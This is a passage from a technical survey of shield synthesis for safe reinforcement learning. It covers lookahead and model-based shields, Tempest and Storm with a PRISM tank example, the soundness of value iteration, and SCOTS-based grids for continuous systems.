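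With 18 possible actions, there are up to 1.9 million five-step sequences. The shield usually examines far fewer, since it first follows the agent's choices and tries others only if those choices lead to a violation. It also stores the unsafe sequences it has found.

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and tested several well-known learning agents on them. Every agent violated 24 of the properties. How well the shield worked depended on how early the harm could be seen. In *Assault*, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, but the player can always prevent this by not firing just before it overheats. For this and the other properties where the cause of a violation lies at most ten frames in the past, a horizon of five steps was enough for the two shielded agents to satisfy them all in every test run.

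For many other properties, the shield made no difference. With or without the shield, one of the two agents violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other violated 21. In *Bowling*, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before the ball misses all the pins, so no practical lookahead horizon would help.

The formal guarantee is correspondingly weak. Giacobbe and colleagues call a policy "bounded safe" if it starts a safe sequence of length $H$ whenever one exists. If none exists, the shield lets the agent follow its original policy, so an agent that runs into a dead end in every game can still be bounded safe.

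### Lookahead in a learned model

If no emulator is available, a program can use experience to learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will behave. An earlier method, latent shielding, simulated 15 steps ahead in such a model. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds a second policy that learns only to avoid violations and takes over when the shield rejects an action. It also adds safety critics, which are neural networks that estimate the danger beyond the end of the simulation.

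Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) develop this approach further in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For each proposed action, their program simulates 512 possible futures of 15 steps each and uses the critics to extend the horizon to 30 steps. It allows the action if at least 99% of these futures are safe. In the simulations, the agent follows its current policy after the proposed action, whereas Jansen and colleagues assume that it then acts as safely as possible.

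Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many simulations are needed to estimate the probability of staying safe to within $\varepsilon$. With a perfect model, it takes

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulations to achieve this with probability $1-\delta$. Their settings, $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $m=512$, give a probability of about 99.95%. With a learned model, the required number is four times as high, so the same settings give only about 75% for each check.

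The second result also requires the learned model to be very accurate. For a horizon of 30 steps, the probability it predicts for any set of next states must be within 0.003 of the true one, whatever the current state. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the critics. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when the model, critics and backup policy all still have to be learned.

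The shield can still prevent many violations in practice. The table compares the learning algorithm DreamerV3 with and without the shield over 10 million steps in each of five Atari games.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
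| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance. In *Enduro*, an unshielded agent with a different learning algorithm had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent.

A year later, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, applied the method to simulated robots that navigate by camera. The reward-seeking policy would steer towards a hazard, the backup policy would brake, and this could repeat without the robot making progress. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalised the reward-seeking policy for violations. With both the shield and the penalty, the robots had 41 to 63% fewer violations than with a standard penalty method and no shield, depending on the task and the type of penalty.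 They still had at least 9,000 violations in every task, and they learned more slowly.

Several newer methods rely more on learned estimates of long-term safety:

- *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether the system will stay safe for the next $H$ steps and uses it to correct unsafe actions.
- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate whether a whole course of action, such as following a route, will end safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a shield that judged single steps, and the agents performed their tasks equally well.
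- *ProSh* (2025) proves how an error in the critic affects safety. For a critic error $\Delta$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much the future counts, the safety limit may be exceeded by up to $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is 99 times the critic's error. The excess disappears only as the critic becomes exact.

These methods avoid the exponential cost of a long search, but their guarantees depend on how well the critic has learned.

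### Switching the shield on only where it is needed

A shield that computes at every step slows the agent even when no action needs correcting. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a simple navigation task called Particle World. Checking each action with a logic solver made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions.

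The agents needed a shield, because Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 of them and found none that was safe for every possible input. The best five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each one, a verification program found inputs that would make it choose an unsafe action.

Their solution is to find out in advance where a trained agent can be trusted:

1. A sampling program divides the space of possible inputs into regions and marks those where it finds no unsafe decision.
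2. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, checks each marked region. If it finds an unsafe decision, the region loses its mark.
3. A clustering program merges the remaining regions, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into a smaller number of larger ones. This may include some safe inputs, which costs time but doesn't reduce safety.
4. During operation, the system switches the shield on only when the current input lies in one of these larger regions.

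An optional step turns the regions into a compact formula, but Corsi and colleagues left it out of their main tests because it made the system slightly slower.

| Task | Slowdown with full shield | Share of time the selective shield is on | Slowdown with selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29 to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1 to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

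Marabou's checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent in Particle World. Corsi and colleagues skipped them in Mapless Navigation, a robotics task, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

The method proves that the agent follows its rules, which link what it observes to what it may do next. It doesn't look further ahead, so rules that ignore braking distance, for example, could still let the agent reach a state where a collision is unavoidable. The proof also applies only to one fixed neural network. If the agent continues to learn, its safe regions may change and the program has to verify them again, so the method is better suited to an agent that has finished training.

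### When no safe action is left

The main weakness of limited lookahead is that the shield may let the agent enter a state where every action is dangerous. With a horizon of one, the small tank can reach level 5 with the valve locked open, and then no action is safe. The merging shields for groups of agents have the same weakness.

Most of the shields in this section have a rule for such states. Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky actions. This lets the agent continue and may reduce the harm, but it can't undo the earlier mistake.

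A longer horizon can prevent some of these situations. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested ten horizons on five small environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their program is given the possible transitions but estimates their probabilities while the agent learns. It normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for $h$ steps with a probability of at least 95%.

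In one environment, Crossroads, the agent chooses one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. In another, Gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows how the trained agents performed.

| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
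| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In Crossroads, a shield with a horizon of up to 75 steps was no better than no shield, but at 100 steps it prevented every violation. A designer who had tried only 6, 25, 50 and 75 steps could easily have concluded that a longer horizon doesn't help. In Gravity, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but also reduced its reward. In the other three environments, the horizon made little difference to safety, and between 3% and 8% of episodes remained unsafe even at 200 steps.

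Even a long horizon doesn't limit the total risk, because the shield evaluates each decision without counting the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the shield always allows an action with an immediate 5% risk of harm and no later risk. An agent that takes it 20 times has a 64% chance of causing harm at least once. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this by adding safety information to the state. It guarantees a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, both during and after learning, but the designer has to know the safety-relevant probabilities in advance.

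A shield can avoid dead ends more reliably by allowing only actions that leave a route to safety. Model predictive shielding, which *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes, uses a backup policy and a known set of states in which the system can stay safe forever. Before each action, a program checks whether the backup policy could still reach this set within $k$ steps after the action. If it could, the agent may act; otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately. The backup policy can still reach the safe set because the previous check confirmed a route from the current state.

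The agent is therefore safe for an unlimited time even though the program looks only $k$ steps ahead. The initial state must also have an escape route, and the program must consider every possible outcome. In their work on multi-agent shields, Brorholt and colleagues note that model predictive shielding assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action has only one outcome. The imaginary fence around the robot in unknown terrain, from the section on splitting shields, works in a similar way, since the old shield can always keep the robot inside the area already checked.

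Lookahead with a required escape route underestimates the winning region, unlike plain lookahead, which overestimates it, so this kind of shield may block safe actions. For the small tank, the 17-state invariant from the section on SAT solvers could serve as the known safe set. It includes no state with a level of 6, although the agent can stay safe there by closing the valve. The outflow might be zero in every step, so no backup policy can guarantee that the level returns to 5 within any fixed number of steps. The shield therefore never lets the level reach 6, however long its horizon.

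A fixed backup policy can also reduce the reward because it ignores the agent's goal. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, simulate safe futures to find which safe action is likely to earn the most reward. In their grid worlds, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path. Their shield keeps its hard safety guarantee, so a horizon that is too short should reduce the agent's reward but not its safety.

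## Shield synthesis for probabilistic models with Storm and Tempest

Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given kind of state, such as an accident. Tempest extends Storm to turn these probabilities into shields. It also accepts stochastic games, in which some moves are random and others belong to an opponent. Storm itself does not analyse such games (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020). It does have methods for agents with incomplete information, which Carr and colleagues used to compute local shields for their map regions.

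### From a program to a table of risks

The user writes the model in the PRISM language, named after an older model checker. The program below describes the small tank with safe levels 1 to 6. An open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1 with equal probability.

```
mdp
module tank
  x    : [0..7] init 3;   // water level
  v    : [0..1] init 0;   // 1 = valve open
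  lock : [0..1] init 0;   // 1 = valve locked
  [open]  v=1 | lock=0 -> 1/3 : (v'=1) & (lock'=1-v)
                        + 1/3 : (v'=1) & (lock'=1-v) & (x'=min(x+1,7))
                        + 1/3 : (v'=1) & (lock'=1-v) & (x'=min(x+2,7));
  [close] v=0 | lock=0 -> 1/2 : (v'=0) & (lock'=v)
                        + 1/2 : (v'=0) & (lock'=v) & (x'=max(x-1,0));
endmodule
label "unsafe" = x=0 | x=7;
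```

The agent can use the "open" command if the valve is already open or not locked. The command leaves the valve open, locks it if it was closed before, and changes the level in one of three ways, each with a specified probability.

Tempest expands this program into a Markov decision process. It starts from the initial state, applies every command whose condition holds, and adds each new state it reaches until it finds no more. The tank model has 32 states, 48 state-action pairs, and 108 transitions. With a thousand levels, the program would be the same length but expand to 4,000 states.

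Pranger and Könighofer call a program like this a "symbolic model", but the term refers only to the program text. Tempest expands the text and stores each state individually instead of solving the model with BDDs.

For each action, Tempest then computes the risk defined in the previous section. If the property has no horizon, the formula uses $p(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$:

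$$\mathit{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p(s').$$

Value iteration computes $p$ in rounds. It starts with $p_0(s)=1$ for unsafe states and 0 for all others. The unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

$$p_{k+1}(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_k(s').$$

In a game, the calculation takes the maximum instead of the minimum in states where the opponent moves. It resembles the fixed-point computation for safety games, but uses numbers instead of sets.

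For the tank, the values stop changing after one round. Three states with a safe level have a positive value: 1/3 at level 5 and 2/3 at level 6 with the valve locked open, and 1/2 at level 1 with the valve locked closed. The BDD-based solver removed the same three states. When the valve is unlocked, the agent's actions have the following risks.

| Valve | Action | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
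|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | open it | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Closed | leave it closed | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | leave it open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Open | close it | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these states, the most permissive shield allows exactly the actions with zero risk. If the property has no horizon, zero risk means that the agent can avoid a violation under every possible outcome, however unlikely. The sizes of the probabilities therefore matter only if the designer accepts some risk.

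A designer who doesn't trust the probabilities can let an opponent choose the change in level. Opening a closed valve at level 3 then has a risk of 1 instead of 0.11, because the opponent can raise the level by 2 twice in a row. Tempest also accepts models that combine chance with an opponent, such as one with random sensor failures and an opponent who controls the demand for water.

### From risks to allowed actions

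The simplest shield uses an absolute threshold $\delta$ and allows an action if its risk is at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the tank's agent may take only zero-risk actions. With $\delta=0.15$, it may also open a closed valve at level 3, and with $\delta=0.3$, it may also close an open valve at level 2. As with the limited-horizon shields in the previous section, the threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over a long run can be much higher than $\delta$.

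Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, also describe a relative threshold $\lambda$. It compares safety values, which are the probabilities of staying safe, and allows an action if

$$1-\mathit{risk}(s,a)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\max_{a'}\bigl(1-\mathit{risk}(s,a')\bigr).$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, the agent may take a risk of up to 10% even when a risk-free action is available. Opening the tank's valve at level 3 has a safety value of 0.89, so the shield blocks it. If the best action has a safety value of 0.6, the shield also allows actions with a value of at least 0.54.

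By contrast, Jansen and colleagues' rule from the previous section compares risks, so it blocks every risky action if a risk-free one is available.

An absolute threshold can block every action in a state, whereas a relative threshold always allows at least one. At level 5 with the valve locked open, for example, the agent's only legal action has a risk of 33%. When no action meets the threshold, TempestPy, the Python library for Tempest, allows the actions with the lowest risk, so the threshold no longer limits the agent's risk.

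### When value iteration stops too early

If the safety property has a horizon of $h$ steps, value iteration needs a fixed number of rounds, and the result is correct apart from rounding errors. Without a horizon, the values may approach the right answer but never reach it, so the program needs a stopping rule. Usually, it stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next.

This rule can be badly wrong when a model changes slowly. Suppose that each second, an old pump has a one in two million chance of failing and the same chance of being replaced by one that never fails. The risk that it ever fails is 50%. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. A program that stops at the first change smaller than one in a million would stop here and report almost no risk. A rule that measures the change relative to the current estimate does better, but it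 still stops at about 25%.

Value iteration approaches the risk from below, so a program that stops too early underestimates the risk, and the shield may allow actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example in which the correct probability is 0.75, but PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 when asked for a precision of one in a million.

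Interval iteration solves this by also computing an upper bound, which starts at 1 for every state whose value is still unknown and works downwards. The true value lies between the two bounds, so the calculation can stop when they are close enough. This can be slow. Quatmann and Katoen's example took about 300,000 rounds, and the pump would need about 13 million.

Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, usually needs fewer rounds. It also tracks the probability that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. For the pump, half of the outcomes decided in each second are failures, so the method finds the answer of 50% after one round. In larger models, the share of failures differs between states, and the method uses the lowest and highest shares as bounds. On practical benchmarks, it was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

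Games have a further difficulty, because the upper bound can fail to converge to the true risk. Suppose the opponent can either wait, which changes nothing, or attack, which causes an accident with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends the game. The upper bound starts at 1. In each round, value iteration takes the higher of 0.3 for attacking and 1 for waiting, since waiting leads back to the same state, whose bound is still 1. The bound therefore stays at 1, although the true risk is 0.3.

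*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) provided the first stopping rule that guarantees a correct result for such games, based on an analysis of the game graph. In the example, an opponent who waits forever never causes an accident, so the program can lower the bound to the value of the best way out, 0.3. In larger games, whether one player can stay in a cycle may depend on the other player's choices, so the program has to look for such cycles again as the bounds change.

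Tempest did not originally use a sound method for games. Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024), in *Playing Games with your PET*, found that Tempest gave wrong answers for 6 of the 13 games whose correct values they knew. For one game, it returned 0.0003 instead of 0.481. Because this game has a simple structure, they suspect that Tempest has other errors besides its stopping rule.

In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer added sound algorithms for games, based on the work of Kelmendi and colleagues. TempestPy now uses sound methods by default for games and Markov decision processes. Shields that earlier versions computed for games call for more caution, at least if the shields have no horizon.

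### Storm's engines and the sizes they handle

Storm can store a model as a sparse matrix or as a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD). The sparse matrix lists every transition with a non-zero probability, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of transitions. An MTBDD works like a BDD, except that its end nodes can hold any number instead of only 0 and 1. The MTBDD for the tank's values $p(s)$ has five end nodes: 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

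An MTBDD can represent a very large model if many parts repeat. But each distinct number needs its own leaf, and value iteration can produce a different number for almost every state. The diagram of the values may then become very large even if the diagram of the model is small.

Storm's three main engines combine these two ways of storing a model differently:

- The *sparse* engine builds a matrix directly from the program and uses it for all calculations.
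- The *dd* engine uses decision diagrams throughout.
- The *hybrid* engine builds the model as a diagram and uses diagrams to find the states with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It then converts the part it still needs into a sparse matrix for the numerical work.

Storm's *Engines* page recommends the sparse engine for moderately sized or irregular models, and the dd engine for large, regular models that need little numerical work. The hybrid engine also needs a regular model, and the model's matrix has to fit into memory.

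Hensel and colleagues tested several configurations on 96 benchmarks with limits of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes.

| Configuration | Solved | Not supported | Out of time | Out of memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 67 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| dd | 40 | 42 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Sparse, sound methods | 73 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Sparse, exact fractions | 43 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
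| Automatic choice | 84 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The dd engine looks weak mainly because it did not support 42 of the benchmarks. Each of the three main engines solved between 74% and 79% of the benchmarks it supported. Choosing the configuration automatically, based on simple features of the program, solved more benchmarks than any fixed configuration. Sound methods added little overhead but still gave two wrong results because of rounding errors. Only exact fractions avoided all errors, and they took far more time and memory.

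Published limits on model size are rough. *A STORM is Coming* (Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, 2017) describes sparse matrices as suitable for small and moderately sized models and MTBDDs as able to represent "gigantic" ones. According to PRISM's developers, its hybrid engine can normally handle 10 to 100 million states on a typical PC, and its MTBDD engine has handled 10 to 100 billion in some case studies.

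PRISM's figure for its hybrid engine does not apply to Storm's hybrid engine. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, PRISM's engine replaces only the lowest levels of the diagram with sparse matrices, whereas Storm's needs a full matrix for the relevant part of the model.

If a sparse matrix uses 16 bytes per transition, a model with 100 million states and five transitions per state needs 8 gigabytes of memory. A model of two of the hot-water tanks from the first section would need 144 megabytes, and a model of three would need about 430 gigabytes.

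*Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) directly compares decision diagrams with explicit storage for stochastic games. It adds an MTBDD-based solver to PRISM-games. The table shows the largest instance of each of four models from the paper, with a memory limit of 16 gigabytes.

| Game | States | MTBDD nodes | Building: MTBDD | Building: explicit | Solving: MTBDD | Solving: explicit |
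|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigating near a human | 17.1 million | 118,262 | 4.8 s | out of memory | 169 s | – |
| Investors in a futures market | 14.6 million | 23,779 | 0.2 s | out of memory | 63 s | – |
| Scheduling on faulty processors | 9.6 million | 39,349 | 4.6 s | 169 s | 6,636 s | 1,934 s |
| Intruder and observer on a grid | 1.4 million | 69,407 | 1.0 s | 19 s | 161 s | 1,558 s |

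The MTBDD-based solver was always faster at building the game, but not always at solving it. In the scheduling game, it spent almost all of its time on value iteration. In the intruder game, it was faster overall because it found the states with a probability of 0 or 1 in 78 seconds, while the explicit solver took 1,544 seconds. Its value iteration was slower, at 83 seconds compared with 15 seconds for the explicit solver.

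### The warehouse experiment

The games in Tempest's first published shield experiments were much smaller. Pranger and colleagues modelled a warehouse with $n\times 3$ shelves, with $n$ from 2 to 20. A robot had to avoid collisions while other robots moved through the same corridors. The shield had a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of $\lambda=0.9$, so it blocked any action whose probability of staying safe for 14 steps was less than 90% of the highest achievable by any available action.

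The games ranged from 5,184 states for $n=2$ to 186,624 for $n=20$, so ten times as many shelves gave 36 times as many states. This growth is consistent with each state recording the positions of two robots, as the states in Tempest's sample output do. Recording a third robot's position would probably bring the largest warehouse to tens of millions of states.

Pranger and colleagues found that a shield that lists allowed actions took as long to compute as one that replaces unsafe actions, since both require the same risk calculations. Tempest synthesised comparable safe controllers faster than PRISM-games did.

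The same paper states that Tempest can solve certain games "without any restrictions on the state space". The restrictions in question concern the structure of the game graph, not its size. When the goal is a good long-run average, PRISM-games requires that one of the players can reach every end component from any state with probability 1. An end component is a part of the game where play can remain forever. Many games don't meet this condition, and Tempest doesn't require it.

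Pranger and colleagues also use these long-run averages for what they call an optimal shield, which enforces good performance instead of safety. In the warehouse, for example, it makes a robot take a detour if waiting for a blocked corridor would hurt performance too much. Meggendorfer and Weininger later found that Tempest's stopping rule for such averages might never take effect in a game. After they changed the property to a long-run average, Tempest failed on two of its own example models with a time limit of one minute.

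### PRISM-games and PET

PRISM-games and Meggendorfer and Weininger's PET solve the same kinds of games but are less convenient for making shields. PRISM-games computes strategies, but Pranger and Könighofer point out that it has no built-in way to export strategies that allow several actions per state, which shields require. PET uses sound methods and can solve games with millions of states within a minute. On 54 models that both tools solved, Tempest took about 40% as long as PET on average, but PET solved 13 models on which Tempest timed out, while Tempest solved only one on which PET timed out. PET can save time by exploring only the states that matter for the value of the initial state. This should help less with shields, because a learning agent may visit many states that an optimal player would avoid, and the shield needs a risk value for every action in those states.

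### Using shields from Python

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use Tempest for reinforcement learning had to read its output file with a program of their own and connect it to the learning software. TempestPy removes this step. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and their environments, and needs only a few lines of Python:

1. The user gives TempestPy a PRISM program and a safety property, such as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state.
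2. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.05, which turns the risks into a shield.
3. A wrapper, a piece of code placed around the environment, applies the shield at every step.

One wrapper gives the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions, which works only with algorithms that can restrict their choices to that list. The other lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe actions. It works with any algorithm, but the replacements may distort what the agent learns.

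The user normally also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into model states. A mistake in this function could make the shield look up the wrong state, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Pranger and Könighofer avoid both this step and writing a model for one family of environments. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that may repeat by accident, and other moving agents. It generates the PRISM program automatically, so the environment and the model match. If other agents are present, the program describes a game in which they act as opponents. Otherwise, it describes a Markov decision process.

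In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls small, and the agents earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In another test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent, with a threshold of zero, quickly learned to reach its goal, while the opponent repeatedly caught the unshielded agent. All results are averages over five runs.

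These environments are deliberately simple, and Pranger and Könighofer don't report how many states each one has or how long the shields took to compute. TempestPy makes shields easier to use but does not make larger models feasible, since Tempest still stores every state explicitly.

The planned symbolic version may help some shields more than others. Computing a shield with a threshold of zero and no horizon only requires finding the states with zero risk, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues' solver did faster with decision diagrams in all their tests. Shields with a positive threshold also need value iteration, which was often slower with decision diagrams. Once the threshold is fixed, however, the finished shield only has to record whether each action is allowed, so an ordinary BDD can store it without the many different risk values.

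## Shield synthesis for continuous systems with SCOTS and UPPAAL

The methods described so far start from a finite model, but the speed of a car or the current in a circuit can take infinitely many values. To compute a shield for such a system, a program usually divides the range of each variable into intervals. The resulting grid cells become the states of a safety game, and the shield allows the same actions everywhere within a cell.

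The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and one with five has 10 billion. If the agent has ten actions, the five-variable system has 100 billion cell-action pairs. A program that processed a million pairs per second would need more than a day just to build the game. Halving the width of the intervals would multiply the work by 32.

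A coarser grid reduces computation but makes the game harder for the agent to win, as the ten-litre bands did for the hot-water tank. Adding variables makes this worse. Even if the states that start in one cell spread out no further during a step, they can end up overlapping four cells in two dimensions and 32 in five. If the grid is too coarse, the solver may classify every cell as losing even though the real system is easy to keep safe.

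### How SCOTS builds and solves the game

Rungger and Zamani (2016), in *SCOTS*, present a tool that builds such a game from a system's differential equations. The agent chooses an action and holds it for a fixed time $\tau$. For each cell and action, SCOTS does the following:

1. It calculates where the system ends up if it starts at the centre of the cell.
2. It calculates how far any other path from the cell could end up from this point.
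3. It draws a box of this size around the point and counts every cell that overlaps the box as a possible successor. If the box extends beyond the grid, the action is unavailable in this cell.

The second step uses a growth bound. Let $r$ be the vector of the cell's half-widths and $w$ a limit on outside disturbances. The matrix $L$ limits how strongly each variable's rate of change reacts to the other variables. The half-widths of the box are then

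$$\beta(r)=e^{L\tau}r+\int_0^{\tau}e^{Ls}\,w\,ds.$$

Suppose a car is between 0 and 1 metres along a road, drives at 10 to 11 metres per second, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared for one second. From the centre of this cell, it reaches 10.25 metres and slows to 9 metres per second. An error of 0.5 metres per second in the initial speed can shift the final position by another 0.5 metres, so the half-widths in position and speed grow from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). The resulting box covers positions from 9.25 to 11.25 metres and speeds from 8.5 to 9.5 metres per second, and it overlaps six cells. The car can reach only five of them, because it cannot pass 11 metres and slow to below 9 metres per second. Including the sixth cell cannot make the shield unsafe, though it may make it more restrictive.

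SCOTS stores the transitions in a BDD and solves the game with the usual fixed-point computation, which gives the most permissive shield for the chosen grid. Rungger and Zamani call the result a controller and don't mention learning agents, but a learning agent could use a safety controller from SCOTS as a shield without any changes. The tool's *Case Studies* page at the Technical University of Munich includes a later controller that runs on a Khepera-IV mobile robot. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) also uses SCOTS to build the finite models for its safety controllers.

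The guarantee covers only the moments when the agent makes a decision. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) describes this as common practice and notes that it assumes suitable cell sizes and time steps. The car in the example travels about 10 metres between decisions, so it could drive through a one-metre obstacle without being in an unsafe cell at the moment of any decision.

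Rungger and Zamani compared SCOTS with other tools on two examples. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables must reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Its grid has 51 × 51 × 35 (about 91,000) cells, and the game has 37 million transitions. In the second, a voltage converter with two state variables must stay within safe limits.

| Example | Tool | Building the game | Solving it |
|---|---|---|---|
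| Vehicle | SCOTS | 100 s | 413 s |
| Vehicle | Pessoa | 13,509 s | 535 s |
| Vehicle | Unpublished tool without BDDs | 2.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Converter | SCOTS | 18 s | 75 s |
| Converter | Pessoa, faster of two settings | 479 s | 65 s |
| Converter | CoSyMA | not reported | 8 s |

The unpublished tool ran on a different processor, but that cannot explain why it was so much faster. Rungger and Zamani attribute its short building time mainly to avoiding the overhead of adding transitions to a BDD one by one. It also used a faster solving algorithm. For small games like these, ordinary data structures can be better than BDDs.

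### Variables that depend on only a few others

In many systems, the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current values. Gruber, Kim and Arcak (2017), in *Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction*, modified SCOTS to use this. Their program builds a separate transition relation for each variable, using only the values that affect it, and then takes the conjunction of these relations. The resulting game is the same as the one unmodified SCOTS builds.

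With $g$ intervals per variable, $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, the original method needs on the order of $g^{n+m}$ steps. The new method needs about $n\,g^h$, where $h$ is the largest number of variables that any single next value depends on. For the vehicle, this lowers the exponent from five to four, which cut the building time from 104 seconds to 2.3.

The saving is much larger for road networks, because the traffic on a road depends only on nearby roads. Gruber and colleagues modelled a main road with a traffic signal at each junction. Each junction adds three stretches of road, and the model divides the number of cars on each stretch into ten intervals. The time to build the game grew roughly in proportion to the length of the network. Gruber and colleagues built the largest game, which had 51 state variables and $3.3\times10^{62}$ transitions, but did not solve it.

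Computing a safety controller for 12 stretches of road, each of which had to stay less than 80% full, took two and a half minutes on a laptop processor with 8 gigabytes of memory. The grid has a trillion cells. The finished BDD takes up 0.9 megabytes, whereas a list of all the allowed combinations of cells and signal settings would need 1.2 terabytes. With 15 stretches, synthesis took 4.3 hours, about a hundred times as long.

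Splitting the transition relation by variable makes it easy to build, but the winning region does not split this way, because whether one road will fill up can depend on how the signals control all the others. A shield also has to record which signal settings are safe, and the number of settings doubles with every added junction.

### Mixed grids and parallel hardware

A system usually needs precise control only near obstacles and other limits, so Hsu and colleagues use several grids at once. Each successive grid doubles the cell width. It also doubles the time step, because if the time step stayed the same, the system might remain in a large cell for many steps.

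The grids use different time steps, so they can't be combined into one game. An earlier method solved the game for the coarsest grid first and then moved on to the finer ones. It could therefore use coarse cells only where the agent could stay safe without ever entering a fine cell. Hsu and colleagues instead switch between the grids in every round, so a coarse cell can also count as safe if it leads to a region that finer control keeps safe. Their algorithm also computes transitions lazily, calculating a cell's transitions only when the solver needs them.

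The test case was a point that moves in circles and has to avoid obstacles by changing its radius. Coarse cells covered almost the whole winning region, with fine cells only around the obstacles and the outer limit. The computation was twice as fast as with the earlier method. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018), a companion paper, also requires the combined region to include every state that would be winning on the finest grid alone. A shield built this way may still allow fewer actions than one built on the finest grid, because an action in a coarse cell has to be safe from everywhere in that cell and for a longer time.

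The tool Mascot adds these ideas to SCOTS. According to *Mascot Scalable Controller Synthesis*, a page by the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), it was five times as fast as SCOTS on a benchmark about reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. MPI-SWS's *Mascot-SDS* describes its successor, which accepts systems with random noise and computes controllers that meet their specification with probability 1. Bulancea, Nilsson and Ozay's *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (2018) instead puts cells of several sizes into one grid.

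Mixed grids reduce the exponential growth but don't remove it. In five dimensions with 100 intervals per variable, a flat boundary across the whole space still passes through 100 million cells.

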